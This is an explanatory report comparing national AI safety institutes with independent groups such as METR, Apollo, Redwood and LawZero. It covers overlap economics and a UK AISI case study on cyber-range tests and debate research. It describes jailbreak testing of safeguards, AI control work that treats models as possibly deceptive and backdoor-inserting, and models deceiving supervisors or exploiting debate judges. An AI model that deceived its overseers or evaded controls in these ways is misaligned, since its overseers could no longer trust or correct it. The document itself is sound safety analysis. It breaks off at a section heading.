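# National AI safety institutes and independent safety research organisations: where they complement each other and where they duplicate work

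## What national institutes and independent organisations are

A handful of private companies build the most capable general AI models, called frontier models. In 2023 the companies did most of the safety testing of these models themselves, and no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Two kinds of outside body now do part of that work. National institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without the power to approve or block a release. Independent organisations are non-profits, companies and university groups, separate from both governments and AI developers, that test the same models or research how to make AI safe.

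National institutes and independent organisations both need specialists who understand the models, money to pay them, and permission from developers to examine a model. All of these are in short supply, which raises three questions. How does testing a model differ from research into making AI safe? What do the two kinds of organisation give each other, and where do they duplicate work? Do more institutes add anything, or do they only spread people, money and access more thinly?

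### How governments came to test AI models

The first national institute grew out of a British taskforce. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most advanced models, and in September renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). On 26 October the Prime Minister announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The government published its plan for the institute on 2 November, the second day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

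The Bletchley summit gave the new AI Safety Institute models to test. Until then, companies had briefed officials about the risks of their models. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes how participating companies committed at the summit to independent testing of their latest models. Governments agreed on an ambition to invest in public capacity for testing models before and after release, UKAuthority reported. By February 2024, the institute said it had begun pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model by an outside body before its public release.

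The institute's founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud, according to the department, in UKAuthority. AISI started in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page.

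Other governments followed quickly. The United States announced an institute in the same month as the summit and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The US centre has since changed its name. Japan set up an institute in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre, Canada announced an institute, and the European Union assigned similar work to its new AI Office. Mohanty and Bharadwaj reported that people were calling this the "Bletchley effect". By May 2024, ten countries and the EU had signed a statement of intent to form an international network.

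Most of these bodies advise rather than regulate. The UK government wrote at the outset that its institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. The EU's AI Office is the exception, because it can request information from developers and apply sanctions under the AI Act (Variengien and Martinet, 2024, *AI Safety Institutes*).

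Araujo and colleagues thought that lacking regulatory powers had helped the first institutes by keeping them small, technical and out of the political fights that come with regulating a large industry. But they acknowledged that an agency with both experts and regulatory powers might write technically sounder rules. An institute without such powers can also test an unreleased model only if the company agrees.

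### Testing a model and working out how to make models safe

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. It resembles a crash test, which shows buyers and officials how well a particular car protects its occupants, but not how to build a safer one. Fundamental safety research is closer to working out how to build the safer car. It is work on why AI systems behave as they do and how to make them safe, and it is not tied to one model or release date.

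The comparison is imperfect because engineers at a crash laboratory know roughly which collisions happen on real roads, while nobody can yet predict reliably how a general AI model will respond to a new kind of request, or find the upper limit of its abilities. A user may also extend those abilities after the test by connecting the model to new tools. Variengien and Martinet concluded that tests that work today may not work on the next generation of models.

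Testers use capability tests to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. They may set it a hacking task, or check whether it has the expert knowledge of chemistry or biology that a weapon-maker would need. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have failed to draw it out. The UK government's founding paper calls the second possibility the "evaluation-capability gap" and lists it as a research problem for the institute.

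Tests of behaviour examine what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, such as whether it deceives the people supervising it or works around their attempts to intervene. A model may be capable of deceiving its operators but almost never do so, or do so only in circumstances that the testers did not think to create.

Safeguard tests examine the protections that a developer puts around a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Testers act as attackers and look for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing or disguising a request so that the protection fails. The result means little without a capability test, because weak safeguards are a much bigger problem on a model that can plan a serious cyber attack than on one with no dangerous skills.

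Much fundamental research concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Capability tests do not solve this problem, and behaviour tests can show that alignment has failed but not how to fix it. The UK government gave its institute a research programme as well as a testing one from the beginning. In its 2023 paper, it warned that evaluations might have fundamental limits as a way of assessing risk, and promised to concentrate on research that academia and industry could not or would not do.

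Research into better evaluations, which the UK government also put on its institute's list of tasks, falls between testing individual AI models and doing more general research, because it produces tests but is not tied to any one model. National institutes and independent organisations both do a good deal of it, so they cannot be neatly divided into testers and researchers.

### The main independent organisations

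METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It became known for measuring what agents can do. METR says it has more recently worked on whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

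Apollo Research focuses on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It has run evaluations for the major AI developers, according to its *About Apollo*. It is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

Redwood Research is a non-profit best known for "AI control", which is research on how to keep a model from doing damage even if alignment has failed. Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* summarises the organisation's first work on the subject, in which researchers used GPT-4 as a stand-in for a deceptive AI and tested strategies for catching hidden backdoors in the code it wrote.

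LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, does the work furthest from testing. Waters (2025) reported in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, launched it in June 2025 to build what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that reasons about the world and gives probabilities for its answers but does not act on its own.

Some of these organisations collaborate with a national institute rather than compete with it. Redwood, for example, worked with AISI to sketch a "safety case" for AI control, a structured argument a developer could use to try to show that a model cannot get around the measures meant to contain it.

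### Who pays, who grants access and who is in charge

Taxpayers fund the national institutes, which answer to ministers. Araujo and colleagues argued that this status ties an institute's agenda to the public interest more firmly than an industry-led body's, and that it may give the institute access to sensitive information held elsewhere in government. The UK government made the stronger claim in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. A drawback of public status is that ministers can change an institute's name, home and priorities, as UK ministers have done.

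Independent organisations answer to their boards and, in practice, to funders who could withdraw their money. METR is funded by donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, with a small part of its income coming from a contract to give technical help to the EU's AI Office. AISI is also among its supporters, so an organisation can be managed independently of government and still take government money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept extensive free use of the companies' models for its tests and research.

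Apollo has dealt with the same conflict of interest differently. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, never makes payment depend on the outcome, and refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Investors fund its product business, while philanthropy still pays for its governance work and part of its research. Apollo Research (2026) also described a board seat for a director who is independent of both the company and its funders and has a mandate to put the mission first.

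Developers keep some influence under both arrangements. They pay METR no fee, but they can deny it access if they dislike its findings. Apollo's payment doesn't depend on its results, but a company that dislikes them can give its next contract to another organisation.

LawZero depends less on developers because it is building its own system. It says its founders chose the non-profit form to insulate it from market and government pressures. Fortune (2026) reported that its backers include the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was also the larger of the two donors to Redwood that the EA Forum lists, as of July 2022. The other, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has also recommended grants to METR, and Schmidt Sciences supports both METR and LawZero. Although the four organisations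 have separate staffs and research programmes, their funding is not fully separate.

Access to unreleased models almost always comes from the developers. The UK's AI Security Institute lists pre-deployment access and close collaboration with companies among its main resources, and METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments. Neither can order a company to provide a model. Araujo and colleagues thought a government body was still in a stronger position, because refusing a voluntary test may lead to a compulsory one. They also noted press reports that some companies had failed to cooperate with the UK institute, and that the institute denied this.

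How much access testers have to a model matters, as well as whether they have any. With black-box access, they send the model questions over the internet and read its answers. White-box access lets them look at the model's inner workings, and some tests need a version from before the developer's final training. Variengien and Martinet warned that the voluntary promises of the time might not be enough for a thorough evaluation. Fundamental research is often less affected, because researchers studying a general question can frequently use a model that is already public.

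### What the first institutes set out to do

National institutes did not invent the testing of frontier models. The field took off within industry and a few non-profits in late 2022 and early 2023, and Araujo and colleagues credit the institutes with enlarging it, partly through partnerships with the researchers who were already there. Their study of the founding period, up to August 2024, concentrates on a "first wave" of three institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, and finds three core functions:

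- **Research** meant mostly practical and experimental work, aimed at questions that governments and companies had to decide. It also included grants and partnerships to build up the field.
- **Standards** meant turning what researchers had learned into guidelines for industry and government. The US centre, inside a standards body, had the most concrete plans of the three. The UK institute worked on methods and left the setting of formal standards to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute.
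- **Cooperation** meant bringing governments, companies and scientists together, for instance through the summits and an international scientific report on AI safety, with Bengio as chair.

Evaluation was part of the institutes' work on research, standards and cooperation. Institutes did research to develop tests, those tests informed standards, and sharing the results gave governments a specific way to cooperate. The emphasis differed by country, though. Only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations by then. Japan planned to use tests from abroad and had said that its institute would not do its own research and development.

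The institutes' work already overlapped, since they were mainly planning or running general evaluations with no special link to their own country. Araujo and colleagues thought it plausible that each additional institute doing the same would add less than the one before. They suggested that countries specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, which are part of the semiconductor supply chain, might work on the governance of computing power, while the UK and Canada advanced research. But Araujo and colleagues also saw a benefit in some overlap, because a second institution can serve as an extra line of defence. This only works if the second institution can catch something the first one missed.

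## How to tell useful overlap from waste

To compare one testing body with two, let V be the value of what a set of bodies finds, measured in any unit that suits the case, such as the number of dangerous behaviours caught before a model's release. V(A) is the value of what body A finds working alone, and V(A and B) is the value of what A and B find working side by side.

A and B are complements if V(A and B) is greater than V(A) + V(B), so that each makes the other more valuable. Suppose a government team can examine an unreleased model but has no method for studying its inner workings, and a university group has the method but no access. They might find a lot by working together, though either would find little alone.

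A and B are substitutes if V(A and B) is less than V(A) + V(B). Two bodies that test the same model for the same danger are usually substitutes, because A will already have found some of what B finds. Substitutes can still be worth paying for, just as many households sensibly buy one smoke alarm for the kitchen and another for the hall. B is worth paying for if the extra value it adds, V(A and B) minus V(A), is greater than its cost.

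One body's work is pure duplication only if it adds no value to what another body already does. Overlapping work is useful redundancy if it still catches errors or would survive the loss of one body.

### What a second tester adds

In a hypothetical example, two testers examine the same model, and each misses a certain dangerous behaviour 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The pair therefore catches the behaviour 84% of the time, compared with 60% for one tester alone.

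Testers with similar training and tools will probably make some of the same mistakes. Let p be each tester's chance of a miss, and let r be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always miss together. The chance that both miss is then:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

| Correlation (r) | Both miss | At least one catches it | Gain from the second tester |
|---|---|---|---|
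| 0 | 16% | 84% | 24 points |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% | 12 points |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0 points |

Even the independent testers are substitutes, since their combined 84 is well short of 60 + 60. At a correlation of 1, the second tester only duplicates the first. Both testers are equally skilled in every row of the table, so the results differ only because of how much their failures overlap. The correlation can also fall below zero, if B is strong where A is weak. B would then add more than 24 points, up to a maximum of 40 if it caught everything A missed.

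A shared blind spot is a cause that makes several testers miss the same thing, such as a common tool, method or funder. For example, if two teams use the same software to question a model, a bug in that software might hide the same behaviour from both. Measuring r directly would take a large set of known dangerous behaviours, so looking for shared causes is usually more practical.

A second body can also be useful as a backup in case the first loses access to new models. Suppose A and B are identical, with a correlation of 1, and each has a 20% chance of losing access in any given year. With A alone, the chance of catching the behaviour is 48% (80% of 60%). If A and B lose access independently, there is a 96% chance that at least one keeps it, and the chance of a catch rises to about 58%. B is then useful even though it never finds anything A could not have found. The gain disappears if a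 single event, such as a developer's refusal to allow any outside tests, would shut out both.

Extra capacity can also look like duplication. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, a paper on military planning by Blanken and Lepore, separates "true redundancy" from "expanded capacity", "portfolio diversification" and "mission overlap". If developers release ten models in a year and one institute has time to test only six, a second institute with identical methods can test the other four.

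### The case for duplication in government

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He described a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau observed that commercial airliners are reliable because they are very redundant systems.

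Landau was arguing against administrators who wanted the units of an organisation to fit together precisely, with no overlap. Such an organisation works only if each unit is perfectly reliable. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a system with enough redundancy could be more reliable than any of its parts, and Landau applied the result to public bodies. He conceded that the cost could be prohibitive, but added that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022). In the invented example, one independent tester would miss the behaviour 40% of the time, two would both miss it 16% of the time, three 6.4% and four 2.6%.

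These gains depend on the testers' errors being independent. If all the testers use a tool that hides the behaviour 10% of the time, adding testers cannot bring the miss rate below 10%. Landau's pilot landed by using parts of the plane that did not share the rudder's fault.

Doran (2011) reports in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that some legal scholars have defended overlapping US government programmes on similar grounds. For example, food stamps and a tax credit for low earners both relieve poverty, and the success of one should not depend on the success of the other. Doran says most academics take the opposite view and want policymakers to reduce redundancy as far as possible. Overlapping programmes are expensive to coordinate, and poor coordination can undermine the purpose they share.

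In 2011, US government auditors counted 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality. Doran argues that such overlap arises because congressional committees have overlapping responsibilities, and each expands its jurisdiction by creating its own programmes. He says Congress does not ordinarily weigh the merits of having several programmes. Similarly, the existence of several testing bodies is not evidence that anyone judged it useful to have several.

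### Using overlap to estimate what nobody found

When two testers examine the same model for the same kind of flaw, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists developed the method to count wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, catch a second group and see what share of it carries marks. The simplest version is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

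estimated total = (flaws A found × flaws B found) ÷ flaws both found

Suppose tester A finds 20 flaws and tester B finds 15, with 10 of them found by both. B found half of A's flaws, which suggests that B finds about half of all the flaws there are. B's 15 would then be about half of a total of 30. Together the testers found 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

Software engineers use the same approach to estimate how many errors remain after several people have inspected a design. Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, points out that the usual models treat the inspectors as statistically independent, and proposes a method that accounts for correlations between them.

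Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the model has 50 flaws, but A and B use the same tool and it can reveal only 30. They might still find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, and the formula would still give a total of 30. They would conclude that 5 flaws remained when the true number was 25. Close agreement between two testers is therefore much more reassuring if they worked in different ways.

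The estimate can also be too high. If A looked mainly for cyber risks and B mainly for biological ones, only two flaws might appear on both lists, and the formula would give a total of 150. The formula works only if both testers had a fair chance of finding the same flaws.

The method is also unreliable when there are few testers. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compares several versions and finds that none is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates are substantially too low. A frontier model with two or three outside testers falls below that threshold. The method can still give a rough minimum if the testers have asked the same question. Bodies that divide the work so that they never overlap save money, but they can't use this check.

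### When parallel research pays

Landau was concerned with doing a known job reliably. The economist Richard Nelson had earlier studied what to do when nobody knows which approach will work. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a study for the RAND Corporation, he considered when the US Air Force should pay for competing development projects. He concluded that the case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very uncertain which alternative was best, and could build prototypes that cost little compared with the whole system.

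According to the summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, parallel work may be a very good strategy if the early stages of development can remove much of the uncertainty. A sponsor can then start several projects cheaply and spend heavily only on the most promising. Sometimes it may even be worth completing several systems, testing them all and ordering the best.

Parallel projects of this kind are substitutes, because the sponsor needs only one to succeed. Suppose a solution is worth 100, and two approaches each have an independent 30% chance of producing it. Each is worth 30 alone. The chance that at least one succeeds is 51%, so together they are worth 51, and the second is worth funding at any cost below 21. If each had a 90% chance, the second would add only 9. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reviewed Nelson's findings and his own earlier work, and found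 that it is worth supporting more approaches when the benefits are larger and any single approach is less likely to succeed.

Fundamental safety research fits much of this description. Redwood is working on containing a model that may be misaligned, while LawZero is trying to build an AI that does not act on its own. These approaches are very different, and nobody knows which will succeed. Pre-deployment testing fits less well, because a tester with a release date to meet has little time to try several methods and drop the weaker ones. Nelson was also writing for a sponsor that could cancel a project, but when separate governments and donors pay for the work, none of them can stop the others' weaker projects.

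### How extra safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards on its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that such efforts could increase the risks they were supposed to reduce, and identified three ways this could happen.

An added safeguard can introduce a common-mode error, which Sagan (quoted by Farnam Street) defines as "a fault that causes all the components to fail". Just as each new guard at a nuclear site is one more person who might be helping the attackers, each new organisation with access to an unreleased AI model is one more place someone could steal it from.

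Sagan's second concern was "social shirking", in which people put in less effort because they expect colleagues to do the job. An AI institute might run a weaker test for cyber risks because it assumes another institute is running a thorough one. The third was "overcompensation", in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks. A developer might release a model sooner because several outside bodies had examined it, even if none had done so thoroughly.

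Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, examined the numbers Sagan used to illustrate shirking. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are therefore 60% effective each, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, the highest for any number of guards. The chance falls to 76% with four guards and to zero with six.

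Bunn showed how much this result depends on the assumption behind it. If each new guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness to 85% of its previous level, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. No public data showed which curve was closer to the truth. Bunn also suggested that extra guards might make each one more effective, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and a larger force can always require two people for critical tasks. He read Sagan's article as a warning to think carefully about numbers, and noted that it did not recommend against hiring more guards.

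Later work partly supports Sagan. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. But Yellman (2006) argued that an earlier article in the same journal as Sagan's had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished between failures that spread from one component to another and failures with a common outside cause. Among AI testers, a failure would spread if one institute copied another's mistaken conclusion, while a bug in software that both had bought would be a common outside cause.

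Public bodies, like guards, can do less when they believe others are covering the same task. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticises earlier studies for treating agencies' actions as fixed. In its mathematical model, a politician decides how many agencies will handle a task, while the agencies choose their own level of effort and may disagree with the politician's aims. In AI testing, the evidence to look for is a test that one body dropped or weakened because it believed someone else was doing it. That may be a sensible division of labour, but only if the body checked that the other test was being done.

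### What overlap costs

The most obvious drawback of overlap is that it spreads scarce staff more thinly. Bunn worried that nuclear sites competing for the same recruits would lower their standards and cut training time, and cited some evidence from interviews that this was happening at US power plants. AI testing bodies also recruit from a small pool. In the invented example, suppose that B hires some of A's best people, and each body then misses the behaviour 50% of the time, whereas A alone used to miss it 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the pair catches it 75% of the time, compared with A's original 60%. At a correlation of 0.6 the pair does no better than A originally did, and above that it does worse. This is fragmentation, the splitting of people, money or access among so many bodies that none can do the work well.

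Tests also have fixed costs, because someone has to design and check them before use. If a test costs £1 million to build and £100,000 to run, four institutes that each build and run their own version would spend £4.4 million. Sharing one version would cut the total to £1.4 million, but any flaw in it would become a blind spot for all four. Sharing makes most sense for routine parts of a test, and least where a missed danger would be most serious.

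Each additional tester also takes up the time of developers' staff, who have to arrange access, answer questions and respond to findings. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues similarly found that contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships faced higher compliance costs where public bodies overlapped. The comparison is loose, since most AI testing is voluntary, but a developer that can refuse a test may respond to a growing burden by admitting fewer testers.

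### Five questions to ask about overlapping bodies

Nobody has the data to calculate V for real institutes. These questions help to judge whether an overlap is useful:

1. Do the bodies ask the same question or different ones? Bodies with different questions may be complements, even if they test the same model in the same week. If they ask the same question they are probably substitutes, and the remaining questions matter more.

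2. Do they use the same method? Shared tools and techniques make results easier to compare, but they also make it more likely that everyone will miss the same thing.

3. Do they have the same access? One body may have had an earlier version of the model, more time, or a view of its inner workings. If every body depends on the same developer's permission, they could all lose access together.

4. Do they have the same paymaster? A shared funder could steer several bodies away from the same subject, or withdraw money from all of them at once. The funding can also run between the bodies themselves, as it does from AISI to METR.

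5. What would be lost if one body vanished? The answer might be a particular finding, a method that no one else can use, or a backup in case another body loses its staff or access. If it is none of these, the body is duplicating work, and its people and money would do more good elsewhere.

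## The UK institute: testing models and researching solutions

AISI tests powerful AI models before companies release them, which is the work news reports usually describe, but much of what it does is research. It has had a research programme from the start, and its 2025 research agenda added work on solutions. This makes it a good example of how testing and fundamental research differ and how each depends on the other.

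### Mandate, staff and budget

The AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. It briefs officials in the UK and other countries, turns its findings into standards and good practice, and works with developers as an independent technical partner. Its research on risks covers cyber attacks, "dual-use" science that could help someone make a weapon, crime, AI systems that act without human oversight, manipulation of people, and effects on society. Ministers ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech when they announced the institute's new name in February 2025, in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

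Three other teams work on solutions. Safeguard Analysis attacks the protections that stop people misusing a model, and looks for ways to strengthen them. The Control team works on containing models that may be misaligned, and the Alignment team works on preventing misalignment. The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that AISI took on this work because it had spent the previous year building evaluations and believed that models' abilities were growing faster than the means of making them safe.

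AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million in total government backing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, reported £240 million awarded in 2025 and about £66 million a year, so the larger sums must cover several years. The US centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV.

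In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The trade association techUK, which had asked for an increase, lists the money in its *Budget Bytes* as part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security.

AISI's agenda describes its teams but doesn't give their sizes, and none of these accounts reports how staff or money is split between testing and research. Any split would be rough. The Science of Evaluations team, for example, checks the statistics behind AISI's own tests, so its work could count as either.

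### How an AISI evaluation works

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily for this kind of evaluation. AISI tested versions of the models without the public versions' cyber safeguards. It had also tested GPT-6 Astra before its September release, the Cabinet Office said in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The article also mentions a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. AISI expects to run Zero Energy on other companies' models later.

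The institute gives priority to testing for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially if the most advanced AI makes them worse. For cyber attacks, its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, to describe attacks that could do serious damage and work out what skills a model would need to carry them out.

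AISI then builds tasks that require those skills. By its 2025 agenda, it had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations. These are quick to run, but AISI found that they often failed to measure the upper limit of a model's ability, so it also asked human specialists to probe models directly. It has since added cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model attempts an entire attack without help.

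In earlier ranges, experts arranged the weaknesses into a chain for the model to follow. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones. AISI said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems and planned harder ranges to find out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

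Zero Energy, one of those harder ranges, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped AISI build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). To succeed, a model had to obtain a credential for an administrator account in the research part of the network. The range took five months to design, build and secure, The Jakarta Post reported.

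The designers did not plant a route to the target, so testers do not know in advance whether the task has a solution. A failure may only mean that the network has no way in, but a success means that the model found a weakness the designers did not plant.

Testers also have to bring out a model's best performance. A team at AISI does this by trying different instructions, giving models extra software tools and sometimes training them further. In Zero Energy, AISI gave the models their objective but no hints. It kept the range off the internet and monitored the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

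AISI repeats its tests because models do not always behave the same way. The counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times come from Help Net Security.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
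| GPT-5.6 Sol (an older model) | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run solved the test in 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Some headlines reported that time, but a typical run took about three times as long.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this range, but they do not prove that it would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). AISI can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is above 78%, but it would need many more runs to tell 95% from 99%.

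The institute shares its findings with the developer. The leader of AISI's attack team told the New York Times that when testers break through a model's safeguards, the company tries to fix the problem and reports back. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Zero Energy tested ability and involved no safeguards to repair, but its results supported OpenAI's own judgement that both models had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability.

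Publication is the last step, and AISI publishes only part of its work. AISI says the work is too sensitive to publish all its methods, and its research agenda leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science. It published a summary and a technical report on Zero Energy, and the NCSC issued advice to organisations alongside them.

AISI also combined two years of test results to show trends in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The share of apprentice-level cyber tasks that models completed had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Safeguards had also improved. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had increased about 40-fold between model generations,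 from minutes to several hours, but they could still bypass the safeguards on every system they tested.

### What a government can learn from Zero Energy

The most useful information for a government is probably how fast models are improving. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra was released and completed a much harder range, Zero Energy, in every uninterrupted run. AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year but still predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian.

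Officials could act on this at once. The NCSC advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days and to take old systems offline if they could not maintain them properly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Organisations may have little time to prepare. Comparable abilities could appear in 2027 in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Users can remove many of the safeguards from such models.

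Officials cannot conclude from this test that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. The network had automated defences but no security team to notice the attack and respond. It was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI will correct this in future versions and plans to test models separately from outside and inside the network.

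AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper might improve the results. That is a reasonable description of what the models can do on this range, but a less convincing one of the danger to real companies, because the missing defenders and the accidental head start made the task easier. The institute can't yet say how far these two kinds of error offset each other.

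In Zero Energy, AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and the results do not show whether the public versions' safeguards would stop one. Because the models were ordered to attack, the test cannot show whether they would ever do so without an order. A government worried about attacks that nobody ordered needs other tests, and eventually a way of training models that makes such attacks unlikely.

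### AISI's research on debate between AI systems

AISI's Alignment team researches "scalable oversight", which looks for ways to reward the right behaviour on tasks that are too complicated for people to judge efficiently. Developers often train a model by rewarding the answers that people prefer, which works as long as people can recognise a good answer. But if a model produces a 5,000-step mathematical proof that nobody has time to check, the reward may go to a proof that merely looks convincing, and training may then teach the model to write convincing proofs rather than correct ones.

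One proposal is debate, which Irving and colleagues put forward in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who rewards the winner. In the example of the long proof, one system defends the proof and the other tries to find a faulty step. The judge then only has to check the step in dispute. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, honesty is the best strategy for both systems, and repeated training should push them towards it.

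The Alignment team wants to build a safety case on this idea, like the one AISI and Redwood sketched for AI control. It is looking for what it calls an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a claim about the system must be true if training has converged, meaning it has settled on the strategy it was heading towards. Here the claim would be that the system is honest. Such a proof does not show that training will converge, so the team also needs evidence from experiments.

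The AI Security Institute, citing 2023 mathematical work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, describes a serious weakness in debate. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument with a flaw that an honest opponent can't find in any reasonable time. The dishonest side needs "polynomial" time and the honest side "exponential" time. If writing an argument of n steps took n² operations and refuting it took 2ⁿ, a 50-step argument would take 2,500 operations to write and about a million billion to refute. The honest debater may be sure that the argument is wrong and still lose, because it can't show the judge where the flaw is.

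In its 2025 agenda, AISI was optimistic about finding forms of debate that avoid this problem, but acknowledged that they might rely on strict assumptions about "stability" (roughly, that small errors in judging the parts of an argument do not overturn the overall verdict). The team planned to look for ways to relax those assumptions.

Other parts of the safety case were also unproven. People who judge debates might keep making the same mistakes, which the systems could learn to exploit. During training, a model might never try the strategies that would show honesty to be the better choice. A model that was honest in training might meet situations in use that its training didn't cover. AISI suggested continuing to train it during use, but that would only keep it honest on average, which is not enough where a single lie could do great harm. The team still had to test whether debate improves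 the performance of real models and whether unanswerable arguments arise in practice.

AISI wants honest models partly so that they can help with further safety research, but it points out that even a completely honest model doing that research could be wrong.

### Zero Energy and the debate research compared

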